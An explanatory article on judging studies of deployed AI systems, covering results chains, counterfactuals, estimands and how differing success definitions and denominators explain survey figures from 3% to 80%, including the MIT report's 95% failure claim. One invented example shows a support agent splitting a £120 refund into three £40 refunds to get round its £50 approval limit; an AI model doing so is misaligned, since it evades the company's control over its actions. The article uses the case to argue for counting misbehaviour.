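# How the definition of success shapes evidence on whether deployed AI systems work

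## What a study of a deployed AI system has to establish

A deployment study examines what happens when an organisation uses an AI system in its real work, such as when a bank gives its analysts a writing assistant, a hospital runs software to flag worrying scans, or a shop uses a chatbot to answer customers on its website. A deployment differs from a pilot, which is a limited trial, often with volunteers and an end date, and from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems on which developers score a model. Deployment studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI systems work, partly because they define success differently and partly because they cover different deployments.

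What a study can establish depends largely on who conducts it. University researchers usually need an employer's permission and records, so they study the companies willing to give both. Consultancies mostly survey and interview executives. Vendors hold detailed logs of how customers use their products and have a commercial reason to publish the successes. AI laboratories can search very large numbers of conversations with their own models but seldom learn what users did afterwards. Governments evaluate their own tools. *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025), a post from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, describes an in-house team of social researchers, statisticians, performance analysts and economists who assess the department's digital services.

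The methods for judging this evidence come from program evaluation, a field older than the technology, which asks whether a policy or service caused the results claimed for it. *An Overview of Program Evaluation*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook by Peter Rossi and co-authors, says the field became a distinct specialty in the early 1970s, after heavy postwar spending on housing, training and health led to demands to know what the money had achieved. The chapter notes that companies use much the same techniques to judge how they select, train and promote staff. The British government's manual, HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), divides evaluation into process evaluation (how delivery went), impact evaluation (what difference the intervention made) and value-for-money evaluation (whether it was a good use of resources). Some AI researchers use the term "program evaluation" more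 narrowly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as often meaning little more than a before-and-after comparison, whereas the textbook sense also includes randomised experiments.

### From licences to results

Program evaluators begin by writing down, step by step, how an intervention should produce its results. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for development projects, calls this a results chain and divides it into five steps: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and final outcomes. The *Magenta Book* calls the last step impact and counts activities among the inputs.

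Take an invented broadband company that receives 10,000 support conversations a month and buys an AI agent to deal with them. An agent, in this setting, is a language model that can look up records and take actions such as issuing a refund, as well as reply. The company's chain might look like this:

| Link | What it covers | At the broadband company |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff and other resources | A year's licences, two engineers, the existing help pages |
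| Activities | Work that turns the resources into a service | Connecting the agent to the billing system, writing its instructions, training staff to take over hard cases |
| Outputs | What the service delivers | 6,000 conversations a month handled by the agent, of which it closes 4,500 without a human |
| Outcomes | Short- and medium-term results for the people who use the service | 3,000 of those 4,500 customers end up with a working connection or a corrected bill |
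| Impact | Long-term results | More customers kept, lower support costs |

The World Bank handbook describes outputs as directly under the control of the organisation that runs the project, while outcomes depend on what people do with them. The broadband company can make the agent handle 6,000 conversations by routing them to it, but it cannot make customers follow the instructions for resetting a router. In the invented figures, 1,500 people a month still have their problem after a conversation that the agent's log shows as closed. Some of them then phone the company, some put up with the fault, and a few change provider.

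The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in 2025, sets out a very similar chain for a hypothetical chatbot on a public website. The chain runs from the chatbot's launch to the number of conversations and issues resolved, then to fewer calls to the department's call centre, and then to more satisfied users and better use of resources. The guidance also lists as a barrier that people who dislike AI may never try the chatbot. It classes "number of user issues resolved" as an output, though by the World Bank's test a resolved issue looks more like an outcome, since the user has to act on the answer. The label probably matters less than who certifies the resolution. Counting an issue as resolved when the chatbot closes the conversation after ten minutes of silence can give a very different total from counting it only when the customer confirms a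 week later that the internet works.

If the broadband company measures only cancellations and finds that they have not changed, it will not know what to fix. Perhaps few customers find the agent, the help pages it draws on are out of date, or it solves problems that were never the reason people left. The handbook therefore recommends indicators for every link in the chain, because measuring only the final outcome can show whether the expected result occurred but not why.

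The word "impact" has two meanings here. In the chain it means a long-term result, such as the number of customers kept. In "impact evaluation" it means the part of a change that the intervention caused. A fall in cancellations is an impact in the first sense even if the agent had nothing to do with it. Rossi, Lipsey and Henry, in *Evaluation*, the eighth edition of the same textbook, accordingly devote one chapter to measuring and monitoring outcomes and several others to isolating a program's effects.

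### Four questions inside "does it work?"

Asking whether a deployed AI system works can mean asking whether it did the task correctly, whether people used it, whether the organisation gained, or whether it did anything it should not have done. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Engineers assess correctness by comparing what the agent did with what it should have done, such as whether the bill was really wrong and whether the correction went through. They do this on test problems before launch and can continue afterwards by reading samples of real conversations. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* does not cover technical benchmarks. It calls them crucial for showing that a system is effective and safe, but says that evaluating the effect on a public service needs a distinct approach and broader sources of evidence.

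An agent can answer perfectly and still go unused because its button is at the bottom of a page that users don't scroll down. Use is easy to measure because the software logs it, which may be why so many accounts of AI at work rely on it. But a company can also increase use overnight by removing its phone number from its website, and the logged use then includes people who had no alternative.

Whether the organisation gains is a separate question from whether the AI system helps customers. If an AI support agent is so tiresome that customers stop asking for help, support costs fall, and the finance department sees a success for a quarter or two. If the agent solves problems well but the company keeps the same number of support staff, with less to do, it pays for the licences as well as the salaries. Customers gain, but the company loses money unless better service keeps enough of them from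 leaving. Whether the agent counts as working then depends on whose gain the evaluator set out to measure.

Finally, a study has to establish whether the model misbehaved, meaning that it broke its instructions, its permissions or its developer's stated rules, whether or not it completed the task. Suppose the broadband company lets the agent refund up to £50 without approval. A customer is owed £120, and the agent pays it as three refunds of £40. The sum is right, the customer is delighted, the conversation closes and the company avoids a cancellation. A study that recorded only correctness, use and gain would count this as a success on all three and would not show that the agent had got round a limit on its authority.

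A count of such events is hard to interpret without the exposure, which is the set of occasions on which the event could have happened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, lists several ways evaluations of deployed AI go wrong, one of which is that the exposure is undefined or differs between the systems being compared. Three split refunds in a month are much more worrying if the agent handled ten refund requests than if it handled 5,000.

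### What would have happened anyway

Questions about gain are causal, and a causal question needs something to compare with. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or tasks without the AI system. The World Bank handbook writes the effect of a program as

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

where Y is the outcome of interest, P = 1 means that the program is in place and P = 0 that it is not. Both terms refer to the same people at the same moment. That makes the formula easy to state and impossible to apply directly, because nobody can observe the same customers in the same month both with the agent and without it. An evaluator measures the first term and has to estimate the second.

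The recent past can be a misleading estimate of what would have happened without the system if the outcome was already changing. Suppose the share of the broadband company's customers who contact support again within a week was 30% in January and fell by one point a month, reaching 25% in June. The agent goes live on 1 July, and the share averages 23% from July to December. The average for the first half of the year was 27.5%, so the vendor can truthfully report a drop of 4.5 points. But if the earlier decline had continued, the second half would have averaged 21.5%. By that estimate, the agent raised the share by 1.5 points. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) illustrates the same problem and recommends at least projecting the earlier trend forward. The projection is also a guess, since no rate can fall by a point a month indefinitely, but it makes the assumption explicit.

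An evaluator can occasionally do without a comparison. The *Magenta Book* gives the example of a project that pipes water to a village, which can be credited with the time that households save on fetching it. The manual allows this only when the evaluator is confident that nothing else would have changed. If the broadband company had no night staff and no plans to hire any, the agent's replies at three in the morning might meet that condition, but its effect on cancellations would not.

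Comparing with other people introduces selection bias, which arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about. Customers who choose the chat window may have simpler problems than those who phone, so a higher success rate in chat may reflect the problems rather than the agent. The World Bank handbook gives three conditions for a sound comparison group. The group should be the same on average as the group that gets the program, it should be likely to respond to the program in the same way, and other changes should not affect one group more than the other. The phone callers in this example fail at least the first condition. Comparisons between organisations raise the same concern, because early adopters of AI may be better run or more eager than those that wait.

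Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises when a study leaves out cases that failed or were withdrawn. If the agent's vendor surveys its current customers after a year, the survey leaves out every company that gave up and cancelled its contract, so satisfaction will look high no matter how many left.

Evaluators group these dangers under internal and external validity. Internal validity is the soundness of the estimate for the case under study, meaning whether the agent caused this change, at this company, in these months. If the company rewrote its help pages in the week the agent went live, a simple before-and-after study cannot separate the two effects. External validity is how far a finding holds for other organisations, tasks, models or periods. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) puts it as a buyer would: "Will the test results hold for my setting?" A flawless study of an agent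 that explains broadband bills may provide little evidence about one that handles insurance claims, or about the same agent after the vendor replaces the underlying model. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a common cause of failure is evaluation under conditions that do not represent the real deployment.

### Saying exactly which effect

"The effect of the agent" is still too vague to measure. Statisticians use the word estimand for a precise statement of the quantity a study aims to estimate, which specifies the effect, the population and the comparison. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) argues that researchers should define the estimand without referring to any statistical model, so that readers can understand what is being estimated before they read about the method. For the broadband company, one estimand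 would be the average change in the probability that a customer cancels within six months, among all customers who contact support, if the company offers them the agent instead of the telephone queue alone.

A study has to state whose outcomes it averages, because that choice can change the answer. Suppose a company offers customers an AI support agent as an alternative to its phone line, and 40% of them use it. Using the agent raises their chance of getting the problem solved by 10 percentage points, and the offer makes no difference to the other 60%. The average effect across everyone who received the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect, is then 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. The effect on users, meaning those who use the agent because it was offered to them, is 10 points. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would quote the 10, while a finance director who pays for the whole roll-out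 has more use for the 4. Neither figure predicts what would happen if the company closed its phone line and made the other 60% use the agent, because those customers may have avoided it for good reasons.

The comparison needs the same care. The agent may look excellent compared with a telephone queue with a forty-minute wait, but it may not compared with the extra support staff the company could have hired for the price of the licences. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* asks evaluators to document business as usual before the AI arrives, because a difference has no clear meaning unless we know what the AI is being compared with.

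Medicine has this problem too. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* says that most trial reports never describe what their treatment effect represents, so readers have to deduce it from the statistical methods. Readers often get it wrong because some methods use data from every patient but estimate an effect that applies only to a subset. Slides on the clinical-trials framework from Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) place the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect to be estimated, directly after the trial's objective and before its design, conduct and analysis.

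Judging or designing a deployment study starts with the outcome definition, the written rule for what counts as success, and then the denominator, the full set of cases from which a reported rate is calculated. The next steps are to account for deployments missing from the evidence, compare the results with what would have happened without the system, and account for the people and tasks that dropped out. The last steps are to check that the metric reflects work properly done and to count misbehaviour. All of this belongs in a plan written before the results come in.

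## Define what would count as success

A definition of success specifies what the evaluator measures, what level is good enough, how long the system has to reach that level, who judges, and which downsides are subtracted from the benefits. If it leaves any of these open, people can agree on every fact about a deployment and still disagree about whether it worked.

The measure of success can be any link in the results chain, from conversations closed to customers kept. The threshold can be any improvement, enough improvement to cover the costs, or a target set in advance. A target makes the verdict depend on hopes as well as results. A company that saves £500,000 misses a target of £1 million, while a company that saves £24,000 meets a target of £20,000.

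The definition should include a start date as well as a deadline, since a year after signing the contract may be only seven months after launch. The judgment of success might come from the vendor's software, the customer, the finance department, or an executive relying on what colleagues say. Costs include the hours staff spend learning the system and checking its work, which never appear on the vendor's invoice. The definition should also specify whether a working system must recoup the money lost on earlier failed attempts.

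### One agent, six verdicts

The invented broadband company's agent closes 4,500 of its 6,000 monthly conversations and solves 3,000 customers' problems. It cost £120,000 to set up and costs £30,000 a month to run. Each problem it solves saves the company £14 in overtime, and nothing else it does saves money. The company therefore saves £42,000 a month, £12,000 more than the agent costs to run. The business case promised a net saving of £100,000 in the first year. Before buying the agent, the company had also spent £90,000 on a chatbot that it abandoned.

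| Definition of success | Who judges | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes at least 70% of the conversations it handles in a month | Vendor, from the log | 75% | Success |
| The agent solves the problem in at least 70% of the conversations it handles | Customers, asked a week later | 50% | Failure |
| Savings cover set-up and running costs within 6 months | Finance department | £48,000 short | Failure |
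| Savings cover set-up and running costs within 12 months | Finance department | £24,000 ahead | Success |
| Net savings reach the business-case figure within 12 months | Board | £24,000 of £100,000 | Failure |
| Savings cover those costs and the abandoned chatbot within 12 months | Auditor | £66,000 short | Failure |

The agent does the same work in every row. The vendor's definition resembles ticket deflection, a common proxy metric covered in a later section. The auditor's verdict depends on the deadline, because at £12,000 a month the company recovers the full £210,000 midway through month 18.

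Which definition to use depends on the decision. If the company is deciding whether to renew the contract, it should compare future savings with future running costs, and savings of £42,000 against costs of £30,000 favour keeping the agent. The money spent on set-up and on the chatbot is gone whatever the company decides. If the board wants to know whether the company's spending on AI has paid off, it should include both of those earlier costs. Leaving out the chatbot would make the company look better at choosing AI projects than it has been, and the distortion grows with the number of attempts it took to find one that worked.

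### What the surveys of 2026 counted

Surveys published in the second half of 2026 put the share of organisations succeeding with AI between 3% and 80%. The highest figure comes from Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), which announces the October results of an annual survey by a business-school research centre and a market research firm. They surveyed 1,416 people at large US companies. Among the leaders, who ranged from managers to chief executives, 80% reported a positive return on investment (ROI) from AI and 28% a strongly positive one. The full study, Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), compares leaders with entry- and mid-level employees for the first time. In it, 73% of leaders and 58% of employees say that AI has significantly changed workflows.

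In the previous year's survey, reported ROI was closer to an impression than to a number from the accounts. Korst and Puntoni (2025), in *Accountable Acceleration*, asked 801 senior decision-makers at US companies with more than 1,000 employees to rate their organisation's return to date, "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". The top rating, "significantly positive", covered clear financial returns or major operational improvements, so a respondent could choose it without knowing of any profit. The 2026 question may be worded differently.

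Most of these organisations measured returns in some way, though not always in money. Among those that did, 46% tracked profits and losses specific to generative AI, and 47% tracked engagement or productivity through things like clicks and hours, which measure only how much the AI was used. Some organisations could not calculate a return at all. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, found that about 11% did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025.

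The lowest figure, 3%, also comes from Gartner, which presented it at a conference for human resources executives in October 2026. Journalists described the threshold in several ways. According to Kelly (2026), in *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) says that the 3% exceeded their targets and that the other 97% could not achieve cost savings through productivity alone. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, and Blake (2026), in *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds*, both say the 3% reached goals for productivity as well as savings.

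Kelly's version and TechSpot's are different tests. A company that hoped to save £1 million and saved exactly that much passes Kelly's but fails TechSpot's. If it saved £500,000, it would fail both, but a reader told that 97% could not achieve savings would assume it had saved nothing. TechSpot does not identify who answered the question. The article mentions 297 chief HR officers, but they answered a separate question, on which 78% reported that their leaders did not agree about where AI creates value.

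*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports the annual global survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in August, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Scaling is a measure of use, and an organisation can scale agents while losing money. Blake (2026), in *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend*, reports that 37% of organisations in the survey saw any effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. The article's title describes this as a stall, but Kelly (2026), in *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, concluded from the same survey that AI was finally paying off for enterprises.

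| Source | Question | Who answered | Threshold | Share reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton and GBK Collective | Return on AI investments | US managers and executives | Positive | 80% |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | Return on AI investments | US managers and executives | Strongly positive | 28% |
| McKinsey, in Blake | Effect of AI on earnings | Respondents to a global survey | Any effect | 37% |
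| Gartner, in TechSpot and Kelly | Cost savings through productivity gains | Not identified by TechSpot | The savings the organisation wanted, or more | 3% |

Other surveys fall between the extremes. BCG's *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026) announced at the end of September that almost 50% of companies generate value with AI, but "value" can mean anything from saved hours to higher profits. TechSpot also cites a January survey by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, in which 56% had seen no cost or revenue benefit. Gartner has a second, much higher figure. Gibson's *Businesses still battle to scale AI* (2026) reports that Gartner surveyed 1,303 people between January and April and found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach.

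Different thresholds for success probably explain most of the gap between 80% and 3%. Among leaders in the Wharton-GBK survey, the share falls from 80% to 28% when the threshold rises from "positive" to "strongly positive", with the same people rating the same investments. What respondents measured may explain much of the rest. Where departments measured AI against efficiency alone, 13% reported strong returns. That measure is the closest to Gartner's question about productivity savings. The remaining ten points could reflect ambitious targets, different respondents, or real differences between the companies. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because Gartner and Wharton-GBK asked different questions of different people.

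Gartner's threshold also depends on how much organisations wanted to save. According to TechSpot, 77% of board members expect AI to deliver value through productivity and cost savings. If boards set targets to match those expectations, many companies could save money and still count among the 97%. After a year, the broadband company's support director could truthfully report a positive return in one survey and say in the other that the company had not achieved the savings it wanted.

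Reported success also depends on the seniority of the people surveyed. In the 2025 Wharton-GBK survey, 45% of vice-presidents and more senior executives called the return significantly positive, compared with 27% of managers and directors. Korst and Puntoni describe the managers as more realistic and closer to the daily work. That may be right, and executives who approved the spending have a reason to judge it favorably. But executives are also more likely to have seen the accounts, so the survey doesn't show which group was more accurate.

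The gap is wider still between what people report about their own work and what they report about their organisation. Gartner (2025) announced that 88% of HR leaders said their organisations had not realised significant business value from AI tools. The same announcement cites a survey of 2,986 employees in which 62% said AI had saved them time. The average saving was 1.5 hours a day for those in roles where AI was relevant. Blake reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of individuals had productivity gains, but only 6% of enterprises qualified as high performers.

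Both can be true, because an employer gains from a saved hour only if it pays for fewer hours or gets something valuable done in that time. In Gartner's 2026 findings, only 21% of the time freed by AI went to more innovative work. Blake describes high performers as companies that fundamentally redesigned their workflows. If McKinsey defines the group partly by that redesign, the high-performer figure is not evidence that redesign is why the group does well.

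### Whether measuring growth brings stronger returns

In the 2026 Wharton-GBK survey, 35% of departments measuring AI against growth outcomes reported strong returns, compared with 13% of those measuring efficiency alone. Chance is unlikely to explain this 22-point difference, because the standard error would be about four points even if each group had only 200 departments. It is harder to determine what caused the difference.

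One reading is that departments use AI differently depending on what they measure. A sales department that has to report new revenue may use its AI tools to win customers, while a department that reports hours saved may use them to write emails faster. CV Viverito, a Gartner analyst, made a similar point at the October conference, saying that the greater opportunity was to use AI for things that weren't possible before. If this reading is right, a department could improve its returns by changing what it measures.

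But causation could just as easily run the other way. A department may measure growth because its AI tools have brought in new customers, or minutes saved because its tools have only shortened meetings. The type of work may also determine both the measure and the result. Sales teams naturally track growth and legal teams track hours, and AI may be more useful in one than in the other. Returns differed widely by industry in the 2025 survey, with 88% of respondents in technology and telecoms reporting positive returns, compared with 54% in retail.

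Growth may also be an easier test to pass. If a company's revenue rises by 8% in a year when it introduced AI, raised its prices and lost a competitor, its managers can credit any share of the rise to AI. Claims about efficiency are easier to check, because the finance department knows whether the wage bill fell. Two departments with identical results could then report different returns only because one used a more generous measure.

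The number of measures could also matter, because the comparison is between departments that measure growth, perhaps along with other things, and departments that measure only efficiency. Suppose each measure has a 13% chance of looking strong, and a manager reports a strong return if at least one does. With three independent measures, the chance of reporting a strong return is 1 − 0.87³, or 34%, almost exactly the figure for the growth group. Real measures overlap, so the true effect would be smaller. Still, organisations that measured returns in 2025 used 3.6 measures on average, and by this calculation a gap of this size could arise even if the AI worked equally well in both groups.

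Two more results from the same survey suggest that using growth measures is partly a sign that a company is further along with AI. Among organisations with a designated Chief AI Officer, 58% reported strong returns, compared with 24% of those that gave the job to an existing executive. The figures were 50% for companies with one approved AI platform and 9% for those still experimenting. It is more likely that companies still experimenting have had little time to earn anything, and that companies settle on a platform and create senior posts once AI is going well, than that these differences are causal. If they were causal, choosing a single platform would improve returns far more than measuring growth does.

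A company could test the generous-measure explanation by having every department report both growth and efficiency, then comparing departments on the same measure. If the growth-minded departments also saved more hours, that explanation would be much weaker. To find out whether measuring growth *causes* better returns, the company would have to assign the measures itself, ideally at random, before anyone knew the results. The gap between 35% and 13% is a good reason to run that experiment, but for now it is only weak evidence that changing the measures will raise profits.

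### More code and slightly more software

Researchers who count outputs instead of surveying opinions still have to define success. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the effect of AI on software development at several stages, from coding activity to downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

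At the upper end, that is 2.8 times as much coding activity and 1.3 times as many releases, so there was more than twice as much activity per release. Some of the extra activity may have been rework, or the same work cut into smaller pieces. Or the programmers may have written much more code and then had to wait for people to review it, test it and decide what to ship. Activity counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and a company that defined success as more code would have no reason to investigate them.

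Downloads are closer to what software is for, but people have only so much use for new apps. If every developer releases 30% more, many of the new releases will compete for the same users. A single company might use AI tools to gain downloads from its rivals while the total hardly moved, so the tools would have worked for that company but done much less for the economy. Downloads also take time to build up, and they miss software that a company writes for itself. That omission may matter, since Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools.

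An engineering manager might reasonably measure success by releases, and an investor by downloads or revenue. Coding activity is useful for finding where work gets stuck, but it is a poor measure of success for either of them.

### How long to wait

The strongest case for patience comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity, computers and AI, benefit companies only after those companies also invest in things like new processes, retrained staff and reorganised departments. These investments are mostly intangible, and national accounts measure them poorly. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are making the investments and too high once they start to benefit. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in a J shape.

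A hypothetical firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning how the work is done, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10% because the accounts leave out the value of the redesign. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 115 units with the new process. Measured productivity rises by 28%, because the accounts also leave out the redesign that made the increase possible. Anyone who judged the project by measured productivity after the first year would have called it a failure.

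Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used their method to adjust US productivity for the intangibles that went with computer hardware and software. They estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. This is evidence that the mismeasurement can be large for a whole economy over decades, but it does not show that any particular company's disappointing AI project is at the low point of a J-curve.

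Companies seem to be planning for long waits. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that large firms are increasing their spending on AI despite a payback period of five to six years. A survey after two years would therefore find that almost none of them had recovered their money, even if every project was on course. In the 2025 Wharton-GBK survey, a quarter of respondents at companies with at least $2 billion in revenue said it was too early to tell, compared with about a tenth at smaller companies.

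At first, a failing project looks much like one following a J-curve. In both cases, costs come early, benefits are small, and the people in charge ask for more time. If the definition of success has no end date, they can ask for more time every year, and no result could ever show that the project had failed. Savings are also worth less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 10%, a saving of £100,000 five years from now is worth about £62,000 today. Over five years the vendor will also replace the underlying model, probably several times, so a late verdict applies more to the company's AI programme as a whole than to the system it first bought.

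A company can check early whether the J-curve argument applies to it, because the later gains come from complementary investments. In the 2026 Wharton-GBK survey, only 28% of respondents said that AI was fully embedded in their core processes. A company that has bought licences and changed nothing else has no reason to expect the later gains, and it cannot attribute poor results to reorganisation. Spending a year retraining staff gives a company a better claim to more time, though it should still say when it expects the training to improve its results.

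An evaluator can allow for slow returns by setting several deadlines. The broadband company might have required the agent to solve half of the problems it handled by month three, to save more each month than it cost to run by month six, and to recover its set-up costs by month 12. The agent in the example passes all three. At month six the company was still £48,000 down, but it was gaining £12,000 a month, so waiting was reasonable. If the agent had cost more to run than it saved, more time alone would have added to the loss. To justify an extension, its managers would then have had to name a specific change, such as a connection to the engineers' booking system, and give a date by which it would turn the monthly loss into a gain.

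## Check what a success or failure rate is a share of

A success rate depends on its denominator as well as on which cases count as successes. The broadband company's agent solves 3,000 customers' problems a month. That is 67% of the conversations it closes, 50% of the conversations it handles and 30% of all the conversations the company receives. All three rates are correct, but a rate is of little use to readers who don't know which conversations it is a share of.

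The best-known failure rate for AI at work was reported to the public without its original denominator. Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

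### Where the 95% comes from

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives. One chart in their report shows how far organisations had got in adopting general-purpose and task-specific tools. General-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT, help with almost any task. A company builds or buys a task-specific tool for one process, such as sorting invoices or checking contracts.

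| Share of all organisations | General-purpose tools | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, including the 40% that had never looked into one and another 40% that had looked but never run a pilot. Among the 20% that did run a pilot, 5 in 20 succeeded, or 25%. For general-purpose tools, the equivalent figure is 40 in 50, or 80%.

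An investor who wants to know how much of the market has a working task-specific tool can use the 5%. For a company deciding whether to start a pilot, 25% is closer to what it needs because it excludes organisations that never started one.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin made this correction in an episode recorded in February 2026, and concluded that a quarter of custom AI applications rapidly turn a profit. But that changes the denominator again, because the chart counts organisations, not applications, and one organisation can run many pilots. Suppose ten organisations ran five pilots each, and three of the ten had a single success. Then 30% of the organisations succeeded but only 6% of the pilots did, and a headline saying that 94% of pilots had failed would be true. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now running at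 scale, but the report gives no totals, so it can't confirm or refute the claim that 95% of *pilots* fail.

Challapally and colleagues switch between denominators, and journalists added their own. One of the journalists' versions appears in BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025), an early summary of the criticism.

| Where the 5% appears | Share of what | What the 5% achieved |
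|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, chart and note | Organisations | A marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit |
| Challapally and colleagues, executive summary | Organisations | Any return at all |
| Challapally and colleagues, executive summary | Integrated AI pilots | Millions in value |
| Challapally and colleagues, chapter on pilots | Custom enterprise AI tools | Reaching production |
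| Estrada | AI pilot programmes | Rapid revenue growth |
| BigDATAwire | Enterprise pilots | Reaching production |

The report's most positive figure has the same defect. According to the text, workers *from* over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, which would be true even if each of those companies had only one such worker. The chart beside it labels the 90% as the share of employees who regularly use language models. A few pages later, the report puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally at over 40%.

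### What the 5% had achieved

The note under the chart defines a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives remarked that it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. That wording is demanding, and BigDATAwire reported critics' complaint that it makes modest gains look like no progress at all. But the definition requires only weak evidence. A tool could qualify on an enthusiastic manager's remark, and a tool that had saved a great deal of money could fail to qualify because the interviewee worked in another department.

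A project can count as a success if it markedly raises productivity, even without any profit, so the 25% can't be read as the share that turned a profit. Wiblin calls the bar extremely high and says that a project that merely broke even would count as a failure, which is not quite right, because such a project could still succeed on productivity.

Critics also say that a tool had to succeed within six months. That limit comes from an appendix, not from the note under the chart. The appendix gives a second definition of success, deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. The authors also say there that they measured return on investment six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success. They don't explain which definition produced the 5%, so the six-month limit may not apply to it.

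The dates of the research matter more than the wording here. Challapally and colleagues report that large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. On that schedule, a company that began a pilot in November 2024 would have finished in August 2025 at the earliest, two months after the research ended. It would be counted in the chart's 95% even if everything was going to plan. A fairer denominator would include only pilots that began early enough to have succeeded by the time the research ended.

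### Two or three organisations

According to the paper, the chart's figures come from individual interviews, and sample sizes vary by category. If the 5% is a share of all 52 interviews, it represents two organisations (3.8%) or three (5.8%). Those would round to 4% and 6%, but every figure in the chart is a multiple of five, so the figures were probably rounded to the nearest five points.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. For small counts, statisticians can calculate an exact interval from the binomial distribution. If X is the number of successes in a random sample of 52, and the sample has three, the ends of the interval are the rates p₁ and p₂ for which

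P(X ≥ 3 | p₁) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 3 | p₂) = 0.025

For 3 successes in 52, the interval for the true rate runs from 1.2% to 15.9%. At any rate below that range, three or more successes would be surprising, and at any rate above it, three or fewer would be. For 2 in 52, the interval runs from 0.5% to 13.2%. Wiblin says the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower, which is about right.

The interval is far wider for the organisations that ran a pilot, because there were only about ten of them. Three successes out of ten give an interval of 6.7% to 65.2%, and two out of ten give 2.5% to 55.6%. The corrected figure of 25% is a better answer to a company's question than 5%, but it is much less certain, and a company planning a pilot can learn almost nothing about its odds from either figure.

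These intervals account only for chance in a random sample, but the 52 organisations were the ones willing to talk. Estrada reports Challapally as saying that companies often hesitated to share failure rates, which would make the sample look too successful. According to the report's appendix, the bias could run in either direction.

### Commercial interests and a misreported sample

Wiblin objects that the report's authors stood to gain from its conclusions, and describes the four as an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow working on frameworks for AI agents, a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the founder of a start-up that develops and sells agentic systems. The report recommends AI systems that remember and learn, and names NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which vendors succeed. Its acknowledgements mention the collaboration with NANDA, but it has no statement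 of competing interests.

A commercial interest is a reason to look harder at how a count is interpreted, though it doesn't make the count wrong. Here the interpretation is weakly supported. Challapally and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to AI at work is that the tools don't learn. But when they asked people to rate the barriers to scaling, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second. Users did complain that the tools failed to learn from feedback, but in answer to a separate question about core workflows, so learning is one plausible barrier among several.

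Journalists then overstated the evidence behind the findings. Estrada described 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but the report has 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. According to Wiblin, dozens of outlets repeated the larger numbers when anyone wanting to check them had to request the report through an online form.

Estrada also wrote that tools companies build themselves succeed one-third as often as tools they buy, but the report's figures are 33% and 67%, which would make it half as often. It is also doubtful that these are success rates. The text describes them as the share of attempts that reached deployment, but the table lists them, as 33% and 66%, under the heading "% of Deployments", which would mean that companies had bought two-thirds of the tools in use. If they were success rates, the combined rate would have to lie between 33% and 67%, which is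 hard to reconcile with the claim that only 5% of custom tools reach production. The authors also say that they lack precise data on the number of initiatives, which they would need to calculate a success rate.

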